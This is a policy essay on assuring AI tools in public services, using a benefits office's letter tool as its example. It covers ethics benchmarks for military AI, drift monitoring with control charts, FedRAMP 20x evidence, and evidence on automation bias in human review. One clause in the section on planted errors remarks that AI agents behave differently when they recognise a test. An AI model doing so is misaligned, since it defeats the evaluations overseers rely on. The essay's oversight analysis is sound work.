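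Disagreement is likely to be common, since the two experts agreed so little even about the car's cruise control, which was largely an engineering question. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes another DARPA programme, In the Moment, which aims for AI that reflects the reasoning, values and priorities of human decision-makers, at first in military medical triage. If the AI is meant to match a particular medic, there is no need for a single right answer, but someone still has to choose which medic it should match.

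Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by learning from poor decisions. This is a good argument against equating a high benchmark score with good character, but a weaker one against measuring particular conduct, because an observer can count how often a drone marks targets near civilians without deciding whether it has moral character.

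Another philosopher, from a team that DARPA turned down, objected that the agency was paying Raytheon (now RTX) to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. When the magazine asked Asaro whether contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "they do anyway". Publishing the scenarios and difficulty tables would let outsiders check whether contractors had done so. DARPA has promised to make the work public and intends to open the tools to everyone.

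### What scenarios leave out

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language models with multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine. This format makes scoring reliable but leaves out long-term planning, uncertain sensors, enemy deception and much of the complexity of command. The paper warns that a good score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, but it also recommends the benchmark to procurement officers as a test that commercial models must pass. These positions are compatible if passing only qualifies a model for harder tests.

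Adding scenarios to a benchmark helps with omissions that someone has noticed, but *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) objects that nobody can measure what they do not know to measure. This is true of any test, but it matters more when a missed case could be a massacre. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) supports benchmarks as a necessary step that can reveal a model's tendencies and inform operators' training, but holds that they cannot settle questions of moral responsibility or human dignity.

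In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that people should ask whether their present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of what would make a weapon legally compliant. Scoring a single drone does not help answer that question, because a drone that behaves perfectly on every mission might still make governments more willing to fight.

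### Ethics as a testable risk in civilian services

British civil servants face less extreme versions of these problems. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* includes the principle "Treat Ethics as Testable Risk", under which teams should define scenarios, such as a system producing offensive output or unfairly denying someone a service, and include them in their test plans. The framework's methods for assessing ethical compliance include checklists and pass/fail criteria as well as review by an ethics panel.

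At the benefits office, one such risk is that the letter tool's summaries include degrading details about claimants. The office could write 50 letters that mention drinking, debt or a messy home, and have a model grader flag any summary that repeats those details. Software can run this test after every change to the tool. But if a claimant was evicted because of drinking, a caseworker may need to know about it. The panel should rule on a few such cases, record any dissent and turn its rulings into test letters. It would then need to meet again only when the tool produces a kind of summary the rulings don't cover.

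### Defence rules on tools and approval

Defence ministries also leave approval to people rather than tools. Project teams at the US Defense Department can use its Responsible AI Toolkit to work through questions about their system and find resources for testing and documentation, but officials approve the system. A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in 2024, requires parts of the ministry to name senior officers for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive may have been revised since.

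The American Toolkit's standing is uncertain. In January 2026, the department, now also called the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found that the strategy did not mention ethical use. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", but it does not explicitly rescind the long-standing preference for meaningful human control. The Responsible AI programme still existed in October, when GAO recommended improvements to it, but this does not show that project teams still have to use the Toolkit, or that they do.

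R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the strategy's instruction to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and use them as a primary criterion for purchases. It also quotes an objection that nobody has defined objectivity for a model that assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. Until officials define it, testers will have the same problem they have with "unsolicited ideological content" in the GSA's contract clause.

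The rules on human approval may change too. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said its policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for an update. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the annual defence bill. A narrower definition could exempt a drone like the one in the REBAR trial from senior review, even if its behaviour near civilians had not improved.

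## Checking systems continuously after launch

A system can pass every test before launch and then get worse even if no one at the agency changes it. *Drift* is change over time in a system's inputs, its model or its surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable. Ordinary server monitoring rarely detects drift. A model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*). For example, the benefits office's letter tool would still return summaries within five seconds even if it began leaving out evictions mentioned in the letters.

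### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | Example | Signal for software to watch | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A charity gives tenants a new template letter | Length, language, vocabulary and share of handwritten letters, compared with launch | Whether the tool handles the new letters well |
| The correct answer for a given input | A new rule makes a lost form urgent | Accuracy on newly labelled letters; how often caseworkers override the flag | Mistakes on letters nobody has labelled under the new rule |
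| The vendor's model | The vendor adjusts the model without notice | Version name; nightly results on a fixed set of letters | Changes that affect only letters unlike those in the set |
| Use by staff | Caseworkers paste summaries into decisions | Logs of opened letters and copied text | Whether anyone read the letters they opened |

Changed inputs, or *data drift*, are the easiest to detect because software can compare new letters with those from launch as soon as they arrive. But the tool may read a typed template more accurately than the handwritten letters it replaces, so an alarm about changed inputs is only a reason to investigate.

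When the correct answer changes (*concept drift*), the letters can look the same as before. Suppose a new rule stops a claimant's payments after one missed form. A letter about a lost form is now urgent, but the tool still classifies it as routine. The nightly test still passes because its labels are based on the old rule. Someone who follows policy changes has to tell the testers, who can then relabel the affected letters.

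Labels often arrive late. A caseworker can judge in two minutes whether a letter was urgent, but the office may not learn for months that it wrongly refused a claim. Some labels never arrive. If investigators check only the claims that a fraud tool flags, software can calculate the share of flags that were right but not the share of fraud that the tool missed. To estimate that share, people would also need to review some unflagged claims.

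In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from NIST's AI testing centre, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list delayed, costly and missing labels among the barriers to monitoring. They also note that staff with an approved AI tool may still use others through personal accounts, which the office's logs would not record.

### A control chart for the letter tool

Suppose the tool's urgency suggestion is normally right for 92% of letters. Each week, caseworkers label 200 letters drawn at random, without seeing the tool's suggestions. A *control chart* plots the weekly score against a limit that allows for chance. Engineers commonly set the limit three standard deviations below the normal rate:

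```
0.92 − 3 × √( 0.92 × 0.08 / 200 ) = 0.862
```

The alarm therefore sounds when the tool gets 172 or fewer of the 200 letters right, or 86%.

If the true accuracy falls to 88%, the tool will get about 176 of the checked letters right in an average week, which is still above the limit. The chance of an alarm is about 22% each week, so the office will wait four to five weeks on average for one, with an 8% chance of still waiting after ten weeks. At 20,000 letters a week, the tool would make about 3,600 extra mistakes during an average wait. A fall to 80% would be much easier to catch, with a 99% chance of an alarm in the first week.

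The office can detect smaller declines sooner by accepting more false alarms or labelling more letters. The table assumes that each label takes two minutes.

| Letters labelled each week | Alarm at or below | Staff time each week | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 right (80%) | 1.7 hours | 3.4 years | 14 weeks |
| 200 | 172 right (86%) | 6.7 hours | 7 years | 4.5 weeks |
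| 200 | 176 right (88%) | 6.7 hours | 33 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 400 | 351 right (88%) | 13.3 hours | 9 years | 2.2 weeks |

With 200 letters, the higher limit seems to be a good trade-off. One false alarm every 33 weeks is tolerable for one chart, but an office with 20 charts like this would get one about every 12 days, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

The office can also make better use of its existing labels by checking the total for every four weeks. At 88% accuracy, a three-standard-deviation limit on 800 letters gives an 82% chance of an alarm, compared with 63% for four separate weekly checks. The office should use both, because the four-week check is slower to detect a sudden collapse in accuracy.

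Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the tool handles rare cases. If one letter in 100 is urgent, the weekly sample contains about two. If the tool stopped flagging urgent letters completely, its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, which the chart would almost never detect. Caseworkers eventually read every letter, so they could mark the urgent ones. That would give the office about 200 urgent letters a week for a separate chart.

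### Deciding when to test again

A control chart detects a problem only after the tool has made mistakes on real letters. When the office knows about a change in advance, it can test the tool before the change takes effect.

A new model version is the simplest trigger for a recheck, because software can read the version name and rerun the test letters. Caseworkers still have to judge some of the new summaries.

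A new user group requires new test cases. Suppose the office takes over a district where many claimants write in Spanish. The old test has no letters in Spanish, so rerunning it would give the same score. Software can detect the new language, but people have to collect and label letters from the district before the office can test the tool on them.

Other changes leave the software untouched. If managers start using the urgency flag to decide the order in which staff read letters, a missed flag will delay help for a tenant who would previously have had a call the same day. This change in impact may well count as a "significant modification" under M-25-21, but an automated trigger that monitors only code and model versions would not detect it.

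M-25-21 leaves the agency to decide whether a change is significant. The project team knows most about the change but has a reason to call it minor, because a new impact assessment could delay its work by weeks. The office could agree on a list of changes that always count as significant, such as a new use or a new group of claimants, and have an official outside the team decide the other cases. It should run the quick automated tests after every change, even a minor one. The official can then see the results before deciding whether the change also needs the labor-intensive human work.

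### What FedRAMP 20x collects automatically

Cloud security has a working example of continuous evidence. FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies the security of cloud services, including many AI products, for federal agencies. Teuscher (2025), who led the submissions for several cloud products in a FedRAMP pilot, describes the older process, Rev5, in *Automating the RMF*. A provider writes a security plan that often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages, and an outside assessor checks it each year. The plan can be out of date soon after the assessor finishes.

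FedRAMP announced a replacement, 20x, in March 2025. 20x replaces much of the written plan with *Key Security Indicators*, security capabilities that a provider has to demonstrate. One requirement in the first pilot was to configure all resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic. Software can retrieve a list of servers and their network settings from the cloud platform, then report any server that accepts traffic it shouldn't. The first pilot had 51 requirements of this kind, and FedRAMP aimed to automate validation of more than 80% of its requirements.

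FedRAMP's current rules (2026) set the amount of automation by class. Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, requires at least two automated methods for each indicator, and Class D, the highest, requires at least four. A provider must verify its evidence within the seven days before it applies. For Classes B to D, it also needs a recent independent assessment.

Under *continuous authorisation*, an official's permission to run a system depends on evidence that is kept current instead of an annual file, and a failed check prompts the official to reconsider. Each agency still authorises its own use of a service, even when the service has a FedRAMP certificate.

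The full version of 20x is new. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the full version would open to applicants in August and that FedRAMP would stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification by early November. Seven products had entry-level Class A certificates, and nearly 100 more had begun the process.

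### Did automation make approvals faster?

Approvals became much faster in 2025, but automation probably contributed little. According to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), GSA estimated that an authorisation took about five weeks after the launch of 20x, down from an average of more than a year. But an update from FedRAMP (2025) gives "under five weeks" as the typical review time for services in the older process's agency authorisation queue. FedRAMP (2025) had also moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. The five-week figure also excludes the time providers spend preparing their evidence.

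The second 20x pilot gives a better idea of how long the new process takes. It opened on November 18, 2025, and the first services received pilot authorisations about 15 weeks later, on March 6 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP limited that first group to three participants and admitted only certain kinds of applicant, so ordinary applicants may wait longer.

Teuscher reports that one or two full-time engineers were enough for his team's submission, with help from AI tools and earlier audits. This is encouraging, but it is one participant's account and doesn't compare the effort with that of a similar Rev5 submission.

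### OSCAL and the problem of adoption

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a standard format for security plans and test results. With it, an agency's software could find every service that failed a particular check, without anyone having to open a document. According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), NIST released the first full version in 2021, and FedRAMP received the first submissions the following year.

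FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first 20x pilot used it either. Agencies could not read OSCAL files, so providers had little reason to produce them, which in turn gave agencies little reason to build software that could read them.

In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring all Rev5 providers to submit machine-readable packages, in OSCAL or another approved format. Most commenters were deeply concerned about the complexity. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) narrowed the full requirement to the highest Rev5 class and gave providers more time. Providers in 20x use FedRAMP's own, lighter data formats.

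An agency that wants machine-readable evidence about AI should start with a question that its staff need to answer. For example, a benefits office might want to know which of its tools run on a model that the vendor will retire next month. A few data fields would be enough to answer this, and staff would notice if a vendor left them blank.

### Why a secure configuration does not mean good decisions

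FedRAMP's proposal uses the term "deterministic telemetry" for a record of a system's state, as distinct from a prediction or a generated description, and forbids using generative AI to produce it. While a model grader's rating of a summary as complete would not qualify, a network setting does, because anyone who queries the same server at the same moment gets the same answer.

This restriction makes the evidence trustworthy, but it also excludes most of what the benefits office needs to know. The letter tool could run on a correctly configured server, pass every security check and still omit an eviction from every summary. Agencies still need the security evidence, because an attacker who could alter the summaries would make any accuracy test worthless. But they should not accept a FedRAMP certificate in place of a test of the tool's work.

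Even in security, automated checks leave some decisions to human judgment. Assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. After reviewing agencies' computer security plans in 1990, NIST could not tell whether agencies used the plans or wrote them only to meet an outside requirement. A provider could similarly reduce automated checks to a formality by choosing ones it knows will pass.

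### Monitoring AI itself

For AI systems, the methods are much less settled. Drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: the system's functions, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, security, compliance and large-scale effects. The benefits office would need infrastructure monitoring to track response times, functional monitoring to catch missed evictions, and monitoring of interactions with people to notice if caseworkers stop opening letters.

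Their report mostly describes problems that practitioners face. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how far a score could move before someone should act, and what to do after an anomaly. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report does not test which methods work, and Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap in their review of 44 studies. Many of those studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic live settings.

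The benefits office can at least decide what happens after an alarm. Each alarm should have a named owner, a deadline and a default action. For example, if nobody has explained a fall in accuracy within two working days, the system could hide the summaries so that caseworkers read the letters themselves.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (June 2026), a British proposal by a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth, concentrates on the handover to live use. It divides assurance into checking before launch, setting a baseline at launch, monitoring in service, and sharing lessons between public bodies. At launch, a department would record the mix of inputs and the system's first scores, set alert limits, and formally hand the system to the team that will run it. Contracts would require vendors to keep version records good enough to reveal unannounced updates.

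The researcher compared this plan with four frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. All four cover checks before launch, but three only imply that someone should set a baseline, while the AI Act goes further. A baseline is necessary because software cannot detect a departure from normal until someone has recorded what normal is. However, a baseline taken from the first weeks may not be typical. A tool launched in August might trigger alarms every winter, when more tenants write about heating. The tool might also be inaccurate at launch, and that poor accuracy would become part of the baseline, so the office needs a fixed minimum score as well.

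The proposal is not government policy, and nobody has tested it in a live service. The researcher did all the coding alone and runs a company that builds related tools, which the paper discloses. About six discussions with officials from two departments helped to refine the plan, but neither department endorsed it. The paper outlines a trial in three to five departments that would measure, among other things, how quickly staff detect problems. Detection speed is the right thing to measure, because a department could complete every step and still not notice a fault until the press reported it.

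### Results from live use

Results from some public bodies' live systems are already available. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model is a reason to monitor for more than known faults, because checks that tracked only the original nationality bias could have missed the new gap between women and men.

The Department for Work and Pensions has published its message-flagging model's precision and recall for 2024. Monthly figures could reveal drift that a single year's figures cannot. If case managers recorded whether each message they reviewed was urgent, including those the model had not flagged, software could calculate both figures without a separate labelling exercise.

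### What complaints and appeals add

Suppose a tenant complains that nobody called her before she was evicted. She has never seen the tool's summary, so her complaint does not mention AI, and a search for complaints about AI would not find it. A staff member retrieves her letter and finds that the tool's summary of it left out a text message she had quoted from her landlord.

Software can then search the last quarter's 260,000 letters for others that quote messages. Suppose it finds 140, and caseworkers discover that 35 of the summaries have the same fault. At that rate, the weekly sample of 200 letters would include one such failure about every 37 weeks, and one extra mistake would not trigger the control chart. Without the complaint, random sampling would probably have missed the fault for months. The office can add some of the 35 letters to its test set and warn other agencies that use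 the same tool.

Complaints are a poor measure of how common a fault is. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that people may not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or they do not know they can. Workshop participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A fall in complaints might mean that the tool has improved or that claimants have given up. The office should use complaints to find faults and random samples to estimate how often they occur.

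Appeals examine decisions more carefully, but their results arrive later. If claimants have a month to appeal and the office takes three months to respond, the share of decisions it overturns in December reflects decisions made in about August. The vendor may have replaced the model since then. The office should store the model version with each decision so it can tell whether the version now in use caused the problem. It should also record why each appeal succeeded, because a claimant who wins by sending a missing payslip may not have exposed a fault in the tool.

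People can also appeal to challenge the rule that the software applies. An accuracy chart would not have shown that Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, because officials would have used the same rule to decide which answers were correct.

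## When human review works, and how to direct it

Every alarm, complaint and appeal at the benefits office eventually reaches a person. Human review costs far more than an automated check, and in some experiments reviewers let most of a system's mistakes through, so the office needs to know which reviews are worth the time.

### Four human roles

People do four different jobs in an assurance pipeline, and a small office may give several of them to the same person.

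| Role | Example | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling test cases | Deciding whether a letter about a lost form is urgent | Expert knowledge of the rules and of real letters | To set the expected answer and send unclear rules back to policy officials |
| Checking outputs | Comparing a summary with the letter | Knowledge of the work and of the tool's usual mistakes | To change or reject an output without asking anyone |
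| Reviewing the evidence | Asking whether 200 letters support the claim | Testing, statistics and some law | To demand more tests and put objections on record |
| Accepting risk | Signing for the tool's use | Understanding of the service and the remaining risks | To refuse, restrict or stop the tool |

The most expert staff should do the labelling, because a wrong label distorts every later test. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 test questions about the US food assistance programme SNAP and had two quality-control experts independently confirm each answer.

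A good labeller may still review evidence poorly. An experienced caseworker might miss that a sample is too small, and a statistician might miss that the test letters never mention late payments.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on checking individual decisions. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO asks in the draft for reviewers trained to understand a system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. The ICO does not count designing the system as human involvement, because the design comes before any real case.

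The official who accepts the risk doesn't need to know how to run the tests, but must be free to reject the tool. If the office has already laid off the staff who used to sort the post, rejecting the tool would leave thousands of letters unopened, and the official's signature would be little evidence that they judged the risk acceptable.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Most policies on human oversight are about checking outputs. Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

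Green argues that these policies all assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests they often can't. If so, the policies give the public a false sense of security, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. They also let the agency and its vendor blame a frontline worker for not catching the mistake when the algorithm harms someone.

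Green would move the main burden from that worker to the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Reviewers' working conditions are also part of the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green has since pointed out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

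### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The experiment closest to the benefits office's work is a randomised trial by Gosciak and colleagues, in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Gosciak and colleagues had written right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

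The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76% right, and even those with the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) got 57%. The suggestions therefore helped on average. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, as the table shows for the 35 questions that sometimes came with one. The last column is calculated from the other three.

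| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Share of suggestions that must be correct to help on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would therefore make caseworkers better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. The 81% is rough because it comes from only four easy questions, but it is reason for an office to consider hiding suggestions on matters its staff already know well.

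The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, whatever the chatbot's quality, so they rejected many correct ones. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Real questions also don't come with a list of four or five possible answers. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention test, but Gosciak and colleagues kept their results in the main analysis because caseworkers have competing demands on their attention at work too.

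Staff opinion is an equally poor guide to whether a tool improves the work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a system that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado used it on real past claims and rated it highly. Its questions were also much better than those in historical records. But officials with the system worked no better or faster than those in the trial without it, though it may have made their work more consistent. Judged only by a user survey or a comparison with old files, the system would have seemed worth buying.

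Human oversight also did little to correct unfair advice in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow an AI's hiring and lending recommendations whether or not it was programmed for fairness. The fair version reduced gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

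In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If a caseworker can accept the letter tool's urgency flag with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the office is adding to the bias towards accepting it.

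### Who resists bad advice

Some groups are less prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, performance in practice rounds and attitudes to AI, but cadets differ from the public in other ways, so the gap may not be due to their training.

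*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across 13 studies. Nine found automation bias, but most of those used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal job. The four that found none all gave experts a task from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so. This is a fair objection to Green's use of general evidence about people, though the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study were doing something close to their normal job and still followed bad advice.

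The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a randomised trial of real decisions in a US county's child protection service, with a sample of 4,681 (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk that a child would end up in foster care. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions, but did not have to follow it.

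Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families in both groups. The teams also did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some work in piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed.

Letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They found that workers who had the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and that these workers spared some Hispanic and low-income families investigations that the score would have triggered.

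The social workers had several advantages over the caseworkers in Los Angeles. They had information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the current allegation. They knew what the score was based on, and they discussed each case with colleagues. The tool also gave them one piece of evidence to weigh instead of a finished answer. A caseworker at the benefits office who reads the whole letter has some of the same advantages, but one who reads only the summary has less information than the tool had when it produced the summary.

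### Sending uncertain outputs to people

An office that can't check everything may use *selective review*, in which software gives each output a confidence score and sends low-scoring outputs to a person. This saves work only if the low scores pick out the mistakes.

Yorke applied a rule of this kind to the classified parliamentary questions, flagging every label with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the configuration. If an office received 10,000 letters a day and spent five minutes on each flagged one, the review would need one caseworker (7.5 staff hours a day) at the low end and about 46 caseworkers (about 342 hours) at the high end.

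The configurations also differed in how well the rule found mistakes. Yorke's default flagged 36.0% of labels. Accuracy was 83.6% among the rest and 69.6% overall, so the flagged labels included about 65% of those that disagreed with the human coders. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of labels, which could have included at most about 3% of the disagreements. Overall accuracy in that configuration was 68.5%, so the shorter review queue did not indicate a more reliable system.

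Yorke warns that the result depends on how the scores were extracted. Each score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer, so the score may not measure the model's confidence in that answer. The experiment shows that an office can't keep an old threshold after changing the prompt, though not that reasoning makes models overconfident in general. The office could set a new threshold by sorting a few hundred labelled letters by score and calculating how many mistakes each threshold would catch and how many hours of review it would require.

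Catching a mistake also depends on the reviewer:

```
share of mistakes corrected = share sent to reviewers × share that reviewers correct
```

Yorke's default configuration flags 65% of the wrong labels, so reviewers who corrected half of the wrong labels they saw would fix about a third of all the wrong labels. The one half is an illustration, because nobody reviewed the flagged labels in the experiment.

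In an online study of 259 clinicians, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that selective review can change how people decide (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). The clinicians read the records of patients with severe breathing problems and chose treatments for three possible causes. An AI estimated the likelihood of each cause. For one group of clinicians, it withheld estimates likely to be misleading and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers the decisions for which the AI withheld estimates or would have withheld them.

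| What the clinician saw | Decisions that were correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's misleading estimates | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad estimates stopped clinicians from overtreating patients, but they still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad estimates. Some may have taken a withheld estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed that it was not. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which estimates to withhold, so the AI withheld every wrong one, while a real system would miss some.

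A caseworker at the benefits office might similarly take a blank urgency field to mean "not urgent". The office could avoid this by sending uncertain letters to a separate queue with no summary or flag. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. In that study, deferral did reduce the harm from bad predictions.

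### Audits, planted errors and blind review

Routing by score can't find mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. In Yorke's default configuration, about 16% of the unflagged labels differed from the human coders' labels, and no threshold-based queue would have included any of them. A random sample of 100 unflagged labels would have contained about 16. The office should therefore audit some unflagged letters at random every week. In US unemployment insurance, according to Magesh and colleagues, state and federal quality teams already review a random sample of decisions each quarter to check that they apply the law correctly and give adequate reasons.

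The office can test its reviewers by planting errors. ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The office could take letters it has already dealt with, write summaries that omit something important and mix them into the queue, which would not affect any claimant. Gosciak and colleagues measured automation bias in much the same way, by writing wrong suggestions on purpose, so the method can show how many errors people miss. Their trial did not test whether planting errors makes people more careful.

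If one reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 52% to 83%. That range is too wide to judge an individual, but the office can get a useful estimate by combining the whole team's results. The planted summaries also need to look like the tool's real mistakes, because reviewers who recognise a test may behave differently, as AI agents do.

The ICO also recommends logging how often reviewers override the system. A low rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its output. If reviewers who override 1% of real summaries also catch 90% of the planted errors, the tool is probably good. The office should break these figures down by outcome, because review can be uneven within a single process. The ICO gives the example of a recruiting manager who considers the successful candidate's whole application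 but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In a blind second review, another caseworker reads the letter without seeing the tool's output or the first caseworker's decision. The experiments support this indirectly. When the AI was wrong, people who had not seen its advice did better than those who had (38% against 19% among the Los Angeles caseworkers, and 62% against 50% among the clinicians). But the unaided caseworkers got only 22% of the hard questions right, so on hard questions a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken. Someone with more expertise has to settle it, which makes blind review expensive. It is best suited to consequential decisions that staff understand well.

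None of this helps if reviewers find the same fault in ten summaries and nobody can switch the summaries off. The office should name a person on each shift who can switch them off without calling a meeting. Experiments on individual judgment can't show whether that power works in practice, so the office should rehearse it. A manager could raise a test alarm, time how long the shutdown takes, and see whether staff can get through a day's post without the summaries.

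### The dispute over staff

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Will reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff. Rojas also said that agents should have minimal privileges and run without a person only where an agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously.

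Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the other side. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences. He was the only other official in Will's account who explicitly defended keeping humans in the loop. Most of the rest emphasised governance, and one, from the National Nuclear Security Administration, described using only specific models under continuous monitoring.

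Rojas is right that agencies can't review every output, and the experiments suggest that a hurried review of everything would miss many mistakes. His conditions make sense for an agent that works on a network. But they would do little to help a claimant if the letter tool left out their eviction, because the network traffic would look normal.

Phogat is right that an agency remains responsible for what its systems do, but that doesn't mean human review will prevent harm. Green's objection applies if the agency's only safeguard is a caseworker with two minutes per file. Unaided staff are not a reliable standard either. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

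Agencies may also be counting on time savings that careful review would use up. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are adopting AI partly to reduce workers' caseloads, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. In the Los Angeles trial, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, and the Colorado system saved no time compared with the control group. Other tools may save more time, but an understaffed agency that buys a tool like these will save time mainly by checking less.

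Staffing cuts also remove knowledge that agencies can't quickly replace. In the commentary *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, Akram (2026) argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, Heckman (2026) reports experts' warnings that rebuilding lost expertise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics will take time. An assurance pipeline depends on experts to label test cases and review evidence, and an agency that loses them can't compensate by queuing more spot checks.

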